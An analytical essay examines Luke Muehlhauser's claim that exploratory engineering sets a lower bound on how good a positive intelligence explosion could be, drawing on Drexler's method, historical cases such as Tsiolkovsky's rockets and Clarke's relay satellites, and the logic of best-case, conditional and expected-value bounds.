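# Exploratory engineering as a way to set a lower bound on how good an intelligence explosion could be

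## The claim and the ideas behind it

Exploratory engineering is the study of systems that nobody can yet build but that known physical law appears to allow. Luke Muehlhauser applied it to the best future that very advanced artificial intelligence could bring about. Near the end of *Engineering Utopia*, a chapter of his book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013), he writes that the chapter's examples of how people might live suggest "a bare minimum for how good a positive intelligence explosion could be". He offers them "in the spirit of exploratory engineering" and says the actual outcome will probably be completely different, "for example much less anthropomorphic".

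The chapter is popular writing and contains nothing more about method than this. The phrase "could be" refers to what is possible, and Muehlhauser puts no probability on things going well. He opens the chapter by reminding readers that nothing in the laws of physics stops humanity from failing and dying out.

A later paper, Muehlhauser and Hibbard's *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), makes it clearer what he means by exploratory engineering. They credit the term to Eric Drexler and describe a kind of research that treats physical law, rather than current laboratory tools, as the limit on technology. Their main example is the physicist Richard Feynman's observation in 1959 that the laws of physics should allow someone to write the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede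 that they stretch Drexler's concept a little by applying it to theoretical models of AI. Applying it to the goodness of a future stretches it further, because physical law can't settle whether a life is worth having.

### The examples

Muehlhauser gives four:

- People would still learn at once that something was injuring them, but the signal would not hurt.
- Nobody would age or die involuntarily, and people whose minds ran on computers could keep backup copies of themselves.
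- Molecular manufacturing, which is proposed production by machines that place reactive molecules with atomic precision, would make food, housing and present-day luxuries available to more or less everyone.
- Far more powerful computers would let people spend whole lifetimes inside simulated worlds as vivid as the real one, such as Pandora from the film *Avatar*.

The word "involuntarily" softens Muehlhauser's claim. He promises no death at all in his heading, but a lower bound is safer if it allows for people who no longer want to live.

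He makes much the same argument each time. He writes that pain results from present human biology and our ignorance of how to change it, not from a law of physics, and that today's AI systems already take in warnings without suffering. He treats ageing the same way, pointing to a jellyfish, *Turritopsis nutricula*, that he describes as biologically immortal. For abundance, he returns to Feynman, who saw nothing in physics that prohibits building objects atom by atom. In each case he concludes that the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or skill, which a sufficiently capable designer could overcome. The argument moves quickly from "no law forbids it" to "someone could build it", and whether the examples would pass a proper feasibility check is a separate question.

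The abundance example has a different kind of gap, because Muehlhauser attributes poverty largely to poor allocation of resources, but the remedy he describes is cheaper production. Poverty could persist in a world with molecular factories if a few people owned the factories and chose not to share. The example therefore depends heavily on the assumption that whoever or whatever runs the world has decent values.

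He also describes the people who would live in this future. They still face challenges, they grow stronger over time, and their emotions become more varied. These details aren't based on physics. He seems to include them for readers who suspect that a world without hardship would be dull, and they matter because the claim is about how *good* the outcome could be.

### Intelligence explosion and the terms around it

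The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician Good (1965), whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. Good thought it beyond question that the better machine could then do the same, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

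Whether the process really runs away depends on how much each gain helps with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out a common way to model this:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is the capability of the AI, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability drives further progress. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If r is above 1, the proportional growth rate keeps rising and the curve approaches a vertical line at a finite date. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if r is negative, progress slows as capability rises. The paper adds a factor that the equation leaves out, the time each generation of AI takes to produce its successor. If that time is fixed, the curve never becomes vertical, however large the improvements.

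Even people who use models with a vertical line seem to expect the real process to depart from the model before capability becomes infinite, perhaps because capability levels off at some very high point. For Muehlhauser's purposes, how high capability gets matters much more than how fast it rises. His examples depend on AI that can work out how to stop ageing or build molecular factories, whether reaching that level takes a month or a century.

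An intelligence explosion would produce a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is slightly stricter, since it requires the machine to outperform every human at all intellectual work.

Whole brain emulation, another route to minds that run on computers, means simulating a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain does. Muehlhauser expects enhanced emulations to speed up research by working on new technology alongside superintelligent AIs. His "digital immortality" also depends on something like emulation, because a person who exists as software can be backed up. Philosophers dispute whether a restored backup would be the same person or only someone very like them. On the second view, digital immortality offers less than it appears to.

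In this report, an intelligence explosion is positive if the resulting systems act on values that humans would endorse. Muehlhauser is less specific, writing of a "successful" explosion and of what could come "if we do AI right". Defining the term by the systems' values is better than defining it by their results. If "positive" just meant that things turned out well, the claim that a positive explosion could be at least fairly good would be true by definition, and the four examples would not be needed to support it.

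"Anthropomorphic" usually describes the habit of seeing human traits in animals or machines. In Muehlhauser's sentence it describes an outcome made up of human minds, lives and wants. All four of his examples fit that description because they start with a life much like the reader's and remove a complaint or add a pleasure.

Good already had a reason to think that things might not stay so familiar. He guessed that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image, with vast artificial neural circuitry, but that machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good was writing about how the machines would work, though, whereas Muehlhauser is writing about the world they would make. Unfamiliar machines would not necessarily make an unfamiliar world, since a machine that works in a very alien way could still look after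 a world full of contented humans if it valued that.

### Lower bounds on ability and on value

A lower bound is a value that a quantity does not fall below, though the quantity may be much higher. Suppose a family has £1,000 for a week's holiday and finds a seaside cottage for £700. Based on similar holidays they have had, they would rate it seven out of ten. The best week they can buy for £1,000 is therefore at least a seven. They know this without looking at any other holidays, and it would still be true if they could have had a nine.

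The family can be wrong in two ways. The owner may already have let the cottage to someone else, or it may be damp and really worth a four.

These mistakes correspond to two kinds of bound. A capability bound is a lower bound on what could be done, such as the fact that the family can afford the cottage. A value bound is a lower bound on how good the best achievable outcome is, such as the claim that their best available week is worth at least seven. To get from the capability bound to the value bound, they need to judge how good a week in the cottage would be, which they can't learn from a price list. Neither bound shows what sort of holiday they will actually have, since they may still book somewhere dreadful.

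Muehlhauser is claiming a value bound, since he writes about "how good" an intelligence explosion could be. But nearly all of his support concerns capability. He argues that physics does not require pain, ageing or expensive cars, and mostly takes for granted that a world without them would be good. Few readers will object in the case of pain and poverty. Living indefinitely is more contentious, and he offers only a quip from Patrick Hayden, who is willing to grapple with the philosophical issues "for as many centuries as it takes".

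Researchers use the same kind of reasoning in more technical settings. Some of the recent models that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reviews count only gains in efficiency, where AI does the same research with less computing power, and ignore gains in intelligence. The paper treats such a model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because the AI could also work on its intelligence and presumably would if that were the better path. The principle is that an extra option cannot make the best option worse. The family loses nothing if a travel agent sends more brochures, as long as they can still choose the cottage. Muehlhauser needs the principle to hold for a whole civilisation with superintelligence, which is much less obvious because its many members may each choose differently.

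### Why the date does not matter

By late 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the research non-profit METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing on 30 November that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to "in the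 near future".

The timing of an intelligence explosion does not affect Muehlhauser's lower bound on how good the world could be afterward. His claim is conditional on a positive intelligence explosion, and physical law will allow the same things in 2130 as in 2030. He argues separately that change could come fast. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who counted nine doublings of the economy in the hunting and gathering era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, and who suggested that if the eras follow a pattern, another transition may be overdue. Timing matters a great deal to people now alive because it affects whether they will see any of these changes.

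### The work a bound requires

Anyone defending or attacking the bound must first state exactly which quantity has a lower bound and under what conditions. They must then choose a reference model, the idealised agent or outcome whose feasibility and value set the bound. For the family, this was the cottage. The model must be consistent with established science, because a model that nobody could realise sets no bound. Putting a value on it then takes ethics as well as engineering. Finally, they must judge the bound against Muehlhauser's own prediction of a much less human outcome, and ask whether a bound based on human wants still holds in a world where few of those wants remain.

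## How exploratory engineering works and why it is not prediction

Muehlhauser took his method from Eric Drexler, an American engineer who has spent most of his career on machines that would build things by placing individual molecules. When Drexler started, nobody could make even one part of such a machine, so he couldn't test his designs and needed another reason for readers to trust them. He developed the designs in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and then in a book, *Nanosystems* (1992). In the book's appendix on method, he calls this kind of work theoretical applied science.

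Drexler compares exploratory engineering to conceptual design, the early stage of an engineering project when people still work with sketches and rough calculations. In passages reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he writes that the two look much the same but serve different purposes. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what future manufacturers could produce, rather than to a product as an ordinary design does.

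### Setting a bound

An exploratory engineer chooses a function, such as putting a satellite into orbit. They then specify a design, using only mature science and as much detail as the claim needs. Wherever they are unsure of a quantity, they assume a value worse than they expect. The design's performance under these pessimistic assumptions is the lower bound.

Drexler's appendix gives two rules for rejecting designs, which Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology quotes in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. One rejects any design that would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. The other, stricter rule rejects any design without adequate support, such as a device that needs materials stronger than any known or described by accepted physical models.

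The computer scientist Nick Szabo adds two exclusions in *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994). He leaves out wormholes because the physics behind them is too new, and a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting because it would need a theory that nobody has. An exploratory engineer can assume better factories than today's but has to work with established physics.

Drexler's main historical example is the rocket. Engineers in the early twentieth century understood the physics of rocket propulsion well and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably accurately, but they lacked the expertise and metalworking techniques to build them. According to Drexler, the engineers who studied the question were still confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

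It is possible to reconstruct the kind of sum they could do. The basic rule for rockets is

Δv = u · ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is its exhaust speed, m₀ is its mass at ignition and m₁ is its mass after burning its fuel. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s, and overcoming gravity and air resistance on the way up takes roughly another 1.5 to 2 km/s. A pessimist might therefore require 10 km/s. They might assume an exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s, although good kerosene engines now reach about 3 km/s in a vacuum. They might also assume that tanks and engines make up 12% of the mass each stage has to lift, which is much heavier than in many real stages.

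On these assumptions, a rocket with one stage cannot reach orbit. It has to burn 98% of its mass, which leaves 2% for tanks and engines that need 12%. With two stages, about 13.5% remains after each burn, so 1.5% is left for whatever the stage is carrying. Such a rocket can reach orbit, but it needs a mass of more than 4,000 tonnes to carry one tonne there. With three stages, about 26% remains after each burn, and a rocket of about 340 tonnes can carry the same load.

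So the bound is one tonne in orbit for every 340 tonnes on the launch pad. A modern Soyuz rocket weighs about 310 tonnes and can carry about seven tonnes into low orbit, which is nearly eight times the bound for a rocket of that weight. The calculation would have been a bad prediction of the Soyuz's payload, but it was correct as a lower bound.

### Why a crude design is enough

The engineer in this example can leave out the rocket's valves, wiring and paint because the 12% allowance covers their weight and nobody doubts that a competent workshop could make a valve. Drexler's appendix covers this under the heading "Confidence despite reduced detail". A claim needs less detail when the design margin is larger, meaning the gap between what the design requires and a pessimistic estimate of what is available. The two-stage rocket's margin is so thin that slightly heavier tanks would make it fail,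 while the three-stage rocket could still carry a small payload if its tanks and engines weighed twice as much.

Pessimism only works when the engineer knows which direction is worse. Slower exhaust is always worse for a rocket, so assuming slow exhaust is safe. A thicker tank is stronger but heavier, so no thickness is a cautious assumption, and the engineer has to assume weak metal instead. A margin also doesn't guarantee that the design will survive an effect the engineer left out. If the upper atmosphere had turned out to dissolve aluminium, a generous allowance for tank weight would not have helped.

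In *Nanosystems*, Drexler describes a crude computer that works by sliding tiny rods back and forth, like a mechanical calculator. Computers had been electronic for decades, and he expected electronic versions to be much faster. But he could calculate the behaviour of a rod with more confidence than the behaviour of electronics at that scale, which matters more than speed when setting a lower bound.

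One workable design is enough to set a lower bound, but an upper bound has to hold for every possible design, including ones nobody has thought of. Someone could study a thousand rockets and find that none carries more than 50 tonnes, but that wouldn't establish an upper bound, because the next rocket might carry 60.

Upper bounds therefore have to come from general principles that apply to any design. *Physical Limits of Computing* describes deriving firm upper bounds on computing from fundamental physics, without reference to any technology. For example, *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd 1999) argues that a device's energy limits how fast it can process information. The maximum rate is 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is the energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer could therefore perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, even if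 it turned all its mass into energy for computing. Nobody has any idea how to build such a computer, but Lloyd's argument doesn't depend on knowing how.

For a lower bound, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reports Drexler's claim that a compact computer could carry out 10²¹ instructions per second. Lloyd's ceiling is more than 10²⁹ times higher. One of Drexler's instructions involves many of Lloyd's operations, so the true gap is somewhat smaller, but it is still enormous. The best computer anyone could build might lie anywhere within it. The review *limits to computation* likewise finds that several fundamental limits "remain substantially loose".

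Drexler aims only "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices", according to a line Phoenix quotes from the appendix. Lower bounds are enough for Muehlhauser's purposes.

### Many designs or one assumption

Another of Drexler's headings, "confidence from 'uncertainty'", can be explained by comparing an engineer with a scientist. An engineer with five different ways to build a bridge has more reason to think that one of them will work, even without knowing which, whereas a scientist with five rival explanations of a disease doesn't know what causes it.

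The size of this effect depends on whether the designs would fail for separate reasons. Suppose each of five designs has a 30% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 30% chance of being true, the probability can't exceed 30%. Adding fifty more designs that rely on that assumption would not raise this limit.

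Enthusiasts can easily miss the difference. Simson Garfinkel wrote in Whole Earth Review (1990) about a student group at MIT that handed out drawings of gears and bearings made of atoms. The members were computer scientists, not chemists or physicists. Garfinkel complained that they assumed other devices would work if these did not, and went straight on to discuss what robots of this kind would mean for medicine and war. His complaint was fair, because having alternatives strengthens the case only if somebody has checked that they don't share a flaw.

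### What would refute the claim

People often mistake exploratory engineering for science, because it involves equations, or for forecasting, because it involves the future. The following comparison may help.

| Activity | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Science | The world works in a certain general way | An observation that conflicts with the theory |
| Ordinary engineering | This product will do its job at an acceptable cost | The product fails or costs too much |
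| Exploratory engineering | People could achieve at least this performance | A mistake in the physics or the sums, or a neglected effect large enough to use up the margin |
| Trend forecasting | A quantity will reach a certain value by a certain date | The date arrives and the value is different |
| Scenario writing | These events could follow one another, and are worth thinking about | An internal contradiction, but rarely anything that happens later |

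A passage on Farnam Street describes science and engineering as facing in opposite directions, with science facing towards the unknown. Exploratory engineers, like other engineers, apply what scientists already know. Their results will therefore seem dull to a scientist looking for new laws, and they will also seem useless to an engineer with a deadline.

Exploratory engineering makes claims about what is possible, so the passing of time doesn't refute them. A forecast that people will land on Mars by 2030 is wrong if nobody does, but the claim that a landing is possible could still be true. Exploratory engineers therefore can't be checked against events in the way forecasters are, and critics can only look for errors in the design.

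Phoenix thinks scientists should check the calculations for specific mistakes and, if they find none, say "I don't know" and let engineers try the idea. That seems reasonable. He goes further and argues that a scientist who says molecular manufacturing can't work, without identifying a substantial problem, is probably behaving improperly.

This puts too much of the burden on the critic. An experienced chemist may have good grounds to doubt a machine with millions of parts before finding the part that fails. That doubt doesn't establish that the machine is impossible, but the person proposing a lower bound is making the claim, so they need to show that somebody competent has looked hard for mistakes. If nobody has looked, the absence of known mistakes is poor evidence for the claim.

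### Possible, likely and soon

Szabo stresses that this work aims to show that a technology *can* happen, not that it *will*. He treats the results as options to consider alongside others, such as reducing population growth or using fewer resources. Drexler makes a similar distinction in *Radical Abundance* (2013), where he describes exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than the "time-bound consequences of human actions".

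Szabo also compares the method with long-range forecasts of climate and population, and thinks those forecasts rest on much more dubious theories. He is unfair to climate science. The physics of how carbon dioxide warms the Earth goes back to the nineteenth century and is at least as mature as much of what Drexler uses. The bigger difference is that someone forecasting the climate of 2100 has to guess how much coal people will burn, while Drexler doesn't have to guess what anybody will do because he isn't predicting what will happen.

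That makes his task easier, but his results alone don't establish much. A technology could be possible and still never arrive because it costs too much, something better comes along, or nobody wants it. Szabo tries to fill part of this gap with what he calls exploratory business plans, which estimate the costs and revenues of ventures such as mining gold on Mars. One difficulty, which he takes from Tim May, is a "product desert", a long stretch of development with nothing to sell. If the route to a possible machine includes one, a private company would probably go bankrupt before finishing it.

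Szabo had a personal interest in the answer because he was thinking about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He remarks that Pascal's wager, the argument that betting on God is prudent, would look better if he could read the "blueprints and spreadsheets for Heaven", but that other people have only written poetry about it. Muehlhauser's description of utopia is still closer to the poetry, since he explains why physics allows each of his examples but offers no designs or costs.

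Robin Hanson raises the question of timing in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He admires *Nanosystems* and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong. But he points out that its conclusions are consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries before reaching the limits Drexler describes. They are equally consistent with growth slowing to a tenth of that rate and continuing for millennia, since physical law is the same either way.

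Hanson guessed, 27 years after Drexler's first book, that people had come 10 to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology and had one to three centuries still to go. A straight-line extrapolation gives roughly 60 to 240 years, so he may have rounded up a little, and nobody really knows how to measure this kind of progress. His point doesn't depend on the estimate. Drexler argues carefully that advanced nanotechnology is possible, then writes as though it might arrive suddenly. Hanson finds no argument for the suddenness, except that people who already had full nanotechnology could do many things quickly. He compares the idea of a sudden arrival to imagining that a helicopter will pick up some hikers and drop them in a distant valley.

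A reader replied that Hanson's estimate was sensible if human minds did all the work, but that progress might well accelerate if sophisticated machine intelligence did much of it. Muehlhauser assumes something close to this. The assumption may be right, but the evidence for it has to come from studying AI, because we can't work out how fast a machine could invent a molecular factory just from knowing that one is possible.

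The chemist Richard Smalley, later the best-known critic of molecular manufacturing, summarized the problem in October 2000. He said that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and that those who call something impossible are probably wrong (quoted in Freitas and Merkle 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). Eleven months later he said that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world".

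### Rockets and very small writing

Past cases offer some check on the method if we ask separately whether people achieved the capability and whether they achieved it in the form the designer had in mind.

The rocket does well on both counts. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation and argued that a rocket burning liquid fuel could leave the Earth. He later worked out how to combine several rockets in stages. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a multi-stage liquid-fuelled rocket. Tsiolkovsky had favoured hydrogen as a fuel and the Soviet engineers used kerosene, but he would easily have recognised the machine. He could not have used his equation to predict that the launch would come 54 years later.

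Feynman's idea of writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin is an even clearer example. Feynman (1960) calculated that this meant shrinking the pages by a factor of 25,000. The smallest dots in a printed picture are about 0.2 mm across, so after shrinking, each would be about 8 nanometres across and would cover around a thousand atoms of an ordinary metal. The design has plenty of margin because the dots would still be much larger than atoms.

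Feynman also offered two prizes of $1,000. According to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, he awarded the one for shrinking a page of text by this factor in 1985. The winner wrote with an electron beam, which was fairly close to Feynman's suggestion of running an electron microscope in reverse to focus a beam of charged particles. The other prize was for a working electric motor no more than 1/64 of an inch on any side. Feynman awarded it in 1960, sooner than he expected. He had hoped that building the motor would require someone to invent a new way of making small things, but the winner built it by working patiently with ordinary hand tools.

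### A Moon ship that would not have worked

In 1939 the British Interplanetary Society, a small club of spaceflight enthusiasts, published a design for a ship to take three people to the Moon and back. The ship would weigh about 1,000 tonnes and consist mostly of small solid-fuel rockets packed in layers, which would drop away as they burned out. Thirty years later Apollo 11 carried three people to the Moon, and two of them landed.

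Like Apollo, the design carried a crew of three and threw away most of its mass in steps. But Apollo used liquid fuel, a rocket about three times as heavy, and a separate small craft for landing, so the whole ship didn't have to go down to the surface and back up.

The 1939 ship would very probably have failed. Flying to the Moon, landing and returning directly takes a total speed change of about 18 km/s, even if the atmosphere slows the ship at the end. If the ship left with a mass of 1,000 tonnes and came home with only one, its exhaust would have to travel at 2.6 km/s or more (18 km/s divided by the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9), even if the rocket casings weighed nothing. The exhaust from solid fuels of the 1930s reached only about 2 km/s.

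The society was therefore right that people could go to the Moon, but this ship could not have taken them there. As exploratory engineering, the design did not establish its lower bound, because it relied on better fuel than its designers had. The 1969 Moon landing doesn't repair that reasoning, since Apollo's engineers proved the capability with a different design.

### Clarke's relay stations

Arthur C. Clarke, later famous as a science fiction writer, belonged to the same society. In October 1945 he published a short paper, *Extra-Terrestrial Relays*, in the magazine *Wireless World*. At the time, long-distance radio bounced signals off the upper atmosphere, which worked unreliably for speech and not at all for television. Clarke proposed putting relays in space instead.

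His argument began with the fact that satellites further from the Earth take longer to orbit it. At about 42,000 km from the Earth's centre, an orbit takes a day, so a satellite in such an orbit over the equator appears motionless from the ground, and an aerial pointed at it can stay fixed. Three such stations, evenly spaced around the orbit, can cover almost the whole Earth apart from the regions near the poles. Each also has a line of sight to the other two, so they can relay a signal from one side of the world to the other.

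None of this required new physics. The orbit follows from Newton's laws, and Clarke could calculate the power needed to send a radio signal over that distance. The stations would run on sunlight. He also needed a rocket several times faster than the German V-2, the best anyone had built, but he could argue that one was possible in the same way Tsiolkovsky had.

Clarke's stations had living quarters for a crew, and regular rocket flights would bring supplies and replacements. The usual explanation is that radio equipment in 1945 depended on vacuum tubes, which burned out, so somebody had to be there to change them. Bell Labs made the first transistor two years later. In 1964 Syncom 3, an uncrewed American satellite weighing less than 40 kg, took up a fixed position over the Pacific. By 1969 the Intelsat organisation had satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, and most of the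 world could watch the Moon landing live.

People achieved the capability almost exactly as Clarke had described it, including the orbit and the spacing around the globe, but with small unattended satellites instead of large inhabited stations. Clarke was also too cautious about the timing. In a letter to the same magazine earlier in 1945, he had suggested that such stations might be half a century away, but the first arrived in less than twenty years.

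The crew can be seen as part of the design margin. Neither Clarke nor anyone else knew how to make a transmitter that would run unattended for years, but he knew that a technician with spare tubes could keep one running. Including people made the stations far heavier and more expensive, but it meant the design did not rely on electronics that did not exist. If he had assumed reliable unattended equipment, his picture of the future would have been more accurate but his argument weaker. A good exploratory design will often look nothing like what people eventually build, because its designer chooses parts that can be relied on in a calculation over parts that would be best.

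Clarke's design also lacked the heavy shielding that a crew living in his chosen orbit for months would have needed. He had no reason to include it, because American scientists only discovered the Van Allen belts in 1958. These are zones of charged particles trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, and the outer belt extends past that orbit. The physical laws Clarke used still hold, but his design also depended on what was in the space around his stations, so a new discovery could expose a flaw in it. This qualifies Szabo's claim that new scientific discoveries would not invalidate designs of this kind because they rest on thoroughly demonstrated theories. If uncrewed satellites had been impossible, Clarke's bound might have needed a considerable correction.

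In his foreword to Drexler's *Engines Of Creation*, Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who supervised Drexler's thesis, cites Clarke's view that predicting the details of future technologies is virtually impossible. Clarke's best-known success is good evidence for this.

Clarke's satellite design is also the past case that most resembles Muehlhauser's claim. Muehlhauser describes a future full of people but expects the real one to be much less human. Clarke's design included a crew, but his lower bound held without one because the crew's job was to keep a radio working, and a telephone call is just as useful if no one lives in the satellite. It is much less obvious that a utopia would be just as good if no one lived in it.

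### Designs that nobody has built

The space elevator has similar origins to the successes. Tsiolkovsky imagined a tower reaching into space in 1895, and Clarke wrote a novel about an elevator in 1979. The modern version is a cable that hangs down to the equator from the same orbit as Clarke's relays, with a counterweight further out to keep it taut. Vehicles would climb the cable without needing to carry rocket fuel.

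The main problem is that the cable has to support its own weight. The sensible solution is to make it thickest at the height of the orbit, where the load is greatest, and thinner towards the ground. If the stress is the same all the way along, then

A(orbit)/A(ground) = exp(48.5/s)

Here A is the cross-sectional area of the cable and s is the strength of the material divided by its density, in megajoules per kilogram. 48.5 is the energy, in megajoules, needed to raise one kilogram from the ground to the orbit while turning with the Earth. For Kevlar, s is about 2.5, and the cable's cross-section would have to be more than 200 million times larger at the top than at the bottom. For a perfect carbon nanotube, s may be as high as 100, and the ratio falls to 1.6. Even if the finished cable had only a quarter of that strength, the ratio would be about 7, which is manageable.

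Drexler's rule doesn't obviously exclude the elevator, because accepted physical models describe a strong enough material. But laboratories have made such material only in very short lengths, and the cable would have to be tens of thousands of kilometres long without a serious flaw anywhere. It would also stand in the way of nearly all satellites, which sooner or later cross the equator below the cable's top. Nobody has achieved the capability, in this form or any other, or shown that it is impossible.

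Many other designs are in the same position. The historian Patrick McCray (2012) describes how space colonies, nanotechnology and life extension, which he calls "exploratory technologies", caught the public's imagination in California from the 1970s onwards. Half a century later, nobody lives in a space colony or has built the kind of molecular factory that Drexler proposed.

People who defend such ideas tend to cite the successes. Rintamaki, for example, notes that there have been very few experiments on Drexler's proposals since 1992, but replies that Babbage and Tsiolkovsky also worked out the theory of computers and rockets many decades before anyone built practical versions. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks thirty years of little progress proves a technology impossible, but it isn't much evidence that Drexler is right. We remember Tsiolkovsky's rockets because they flew, and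 his tower gets much less attention. The same bias affects stories about foolish sceptics. Phoenix mentions Lord Kelvin, who dismissed heavier-than-air flight, but people rarely mention the many scientists who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines.

Finding out how often exploratory designs are eventually built would require tracking a list of them from, say, 1950, chosen without knowing how they turned out. Even then, the designs have no deadline, so successes would accumulate over time and supporters could always say the rest had not been built yet. The cases here are a few famous ones, so they should not be used to calculate a success rate.

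They are more useful for showing where such arguments fail. Feynman's calculation was sound because it left a margin of a thousand atoms in every dot. The Moon ship failed because of a number its designers could have checked in 1939. Clarke's crew would have encountered something nobody could have checked until rockets flew there.

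## State what is bounded and what the bound assumes

It is easy to mistake Muehlhauser's remark about a "bare minimum" for a stronger claim than it is. A reader could come away from his chapter believing any of the following:

- The best-case claim: the best outcome that people could achieve is at least as good as the world he describes.
- The conditional claim: if the intelligence explosion is positive, the outcome will be at least that good.
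- The expected-value claim: if we average over everything that might happen, giving likelier outcomes more weight, an intelligence explosion will be at least that good.

Muehlhauser commits himself only to the best-case claim when he writes "could be", but he is less careful elsewhere in *Engineering Utopia*. For example, he makes a prediction when he calls molecular nanotechnology "the technology we will use to build the future". The distinction matters because a sound argument for the best-case claim can be a very bad argument for the other two.

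### The best-case claim

Let A be the set of outcomes that people could bring about starting from now, and let V(x) be how good outcome x is. Let d be the reference model, in this case the world Muehlhauser describes. If d belongs to A, then

max V(x) ≥ V(d), where x ranges over A

The bound holds because d is in A, and the maximum over A is at least as large as the value of every outcome in A. If people could always improve a little on whatever they had, A would have no best outcome, but it would still contain one at least as good as d, namely d itself.

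The hard part is showing that d belongs to A and working out V(d). Underestimating V(d) does no harm. If someone estimates it at 100 and the true value is 150, the best outcome is still worth at least 100. But if the true value is 60, they have only shown that the best outcome is worth at least 60.

The argument also requires d to be a single outcome. Muehlhauser argues for his four examples one at a time, so at most he establishes four separate bounds. He doesn't show that one outcome could include all four, just as a family with £1,000 might be able to afford either a £700 cottage or a £700 sofa, but not both.

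Two of his examples, a world without death and material abundance, are compatible only if people have few children. If nobody died and the population grew by 1% a year, eight billion people would become about 170 trillion in a thousand years, and growth of this kind eventually outruns any supply of matter. The bound can still hold, but d has to include the limit on births, and some people will value d less because of it.

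The same logic can bound harm, since if some disaster is achievable, the worst achievable outcome is at least as bad as that disaster.

### Why the average could be much worse

Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that things go well, and that the outcome is then worth at least 100. If m is the average value of the other outcomes, the expected value satisfies

E[V] ≥ 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × m

If the other outcomes are no worse than zero, the expected value is at least 30. If they average −50, the lower bound is −5, and if they average −200, it is −110. The bound is negative when m is below about −43. For the bound to reach 100, as the expected-value claim requires, the other outcomes would also have to average 100.

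An exploratory engineer can help establish the 100, but can't get the 0.3 or the value of m from physics, because both depend on what people and machines will do.

A positive expected value can mislead because its sign depends on what counts as zero. Suppose zero is a world with nobody in it and today's world is worth 40. If there is a 30% chance of a good outcome worth exactly 100, and the alternative is extinction, the expected value is 30, which is less than the 40 we already have. If we put today's world at zero instead, the good outcome is worth 60 and extinction −40, so the expected value is −10. The gamble is 10 worse than staying put on both scales, but the expected value is negative only on the second.

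In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that whether it is good or bad for an AI to gain great power depends strictly on its goals. He is inclined to think that if AI can improve itself very effectively, the outcome will depend more on the policies people choose. On this view, evidence that AI could become extremely capable raises our estimate of the best outcome and probably lowers our estimate of the worst, so it doesn't show whether the average outcome gets better or worse.

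Muehlhauser ends his chapter by comparing humanity to a boulder on a mountain peak that will soon roll down one side or the other, and he asks readers which way they will push. He also wants them to decide that "utopia tomorrow" is more important than slight improvements to their lives today. The best-case claim alone can't support this advice about where to put effort. If utopia is worth 100 and the alternative −50, each extra percentage point of probability of utopia is worth 1.5. Readers would still need to know how many points a push is likely to add and what else they could do with the time.

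### Deriving the conditional claim

The conditional claim says more about what will happen than the best-case claim does, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of success. It follows from an argument about choice. Suppose that after an intelligence explosion some agent is in a position to decide what happens next. The agent might be one AI system or a well-coordinated group. The argument has three premises:

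- Outcome d is reachable from the agent's starting position, and the agent can find it and carry it out.
- The agent shares our values, so it ranks outcomes by V.
- The agent's judgement about what its choices will lead to is no worse than ours.

Since the agent could have d, it will choose something else only if it expects the alternative to be at least as good. Since its judgement is no worse than ours, we should expect the same. If x is what it chooses, then

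E[V(x)] ≥ V(d)

We can reach this conclusion without any idea what x is. If we call the explosion positive, the premise about values is true by definition, but the other two premises are not.

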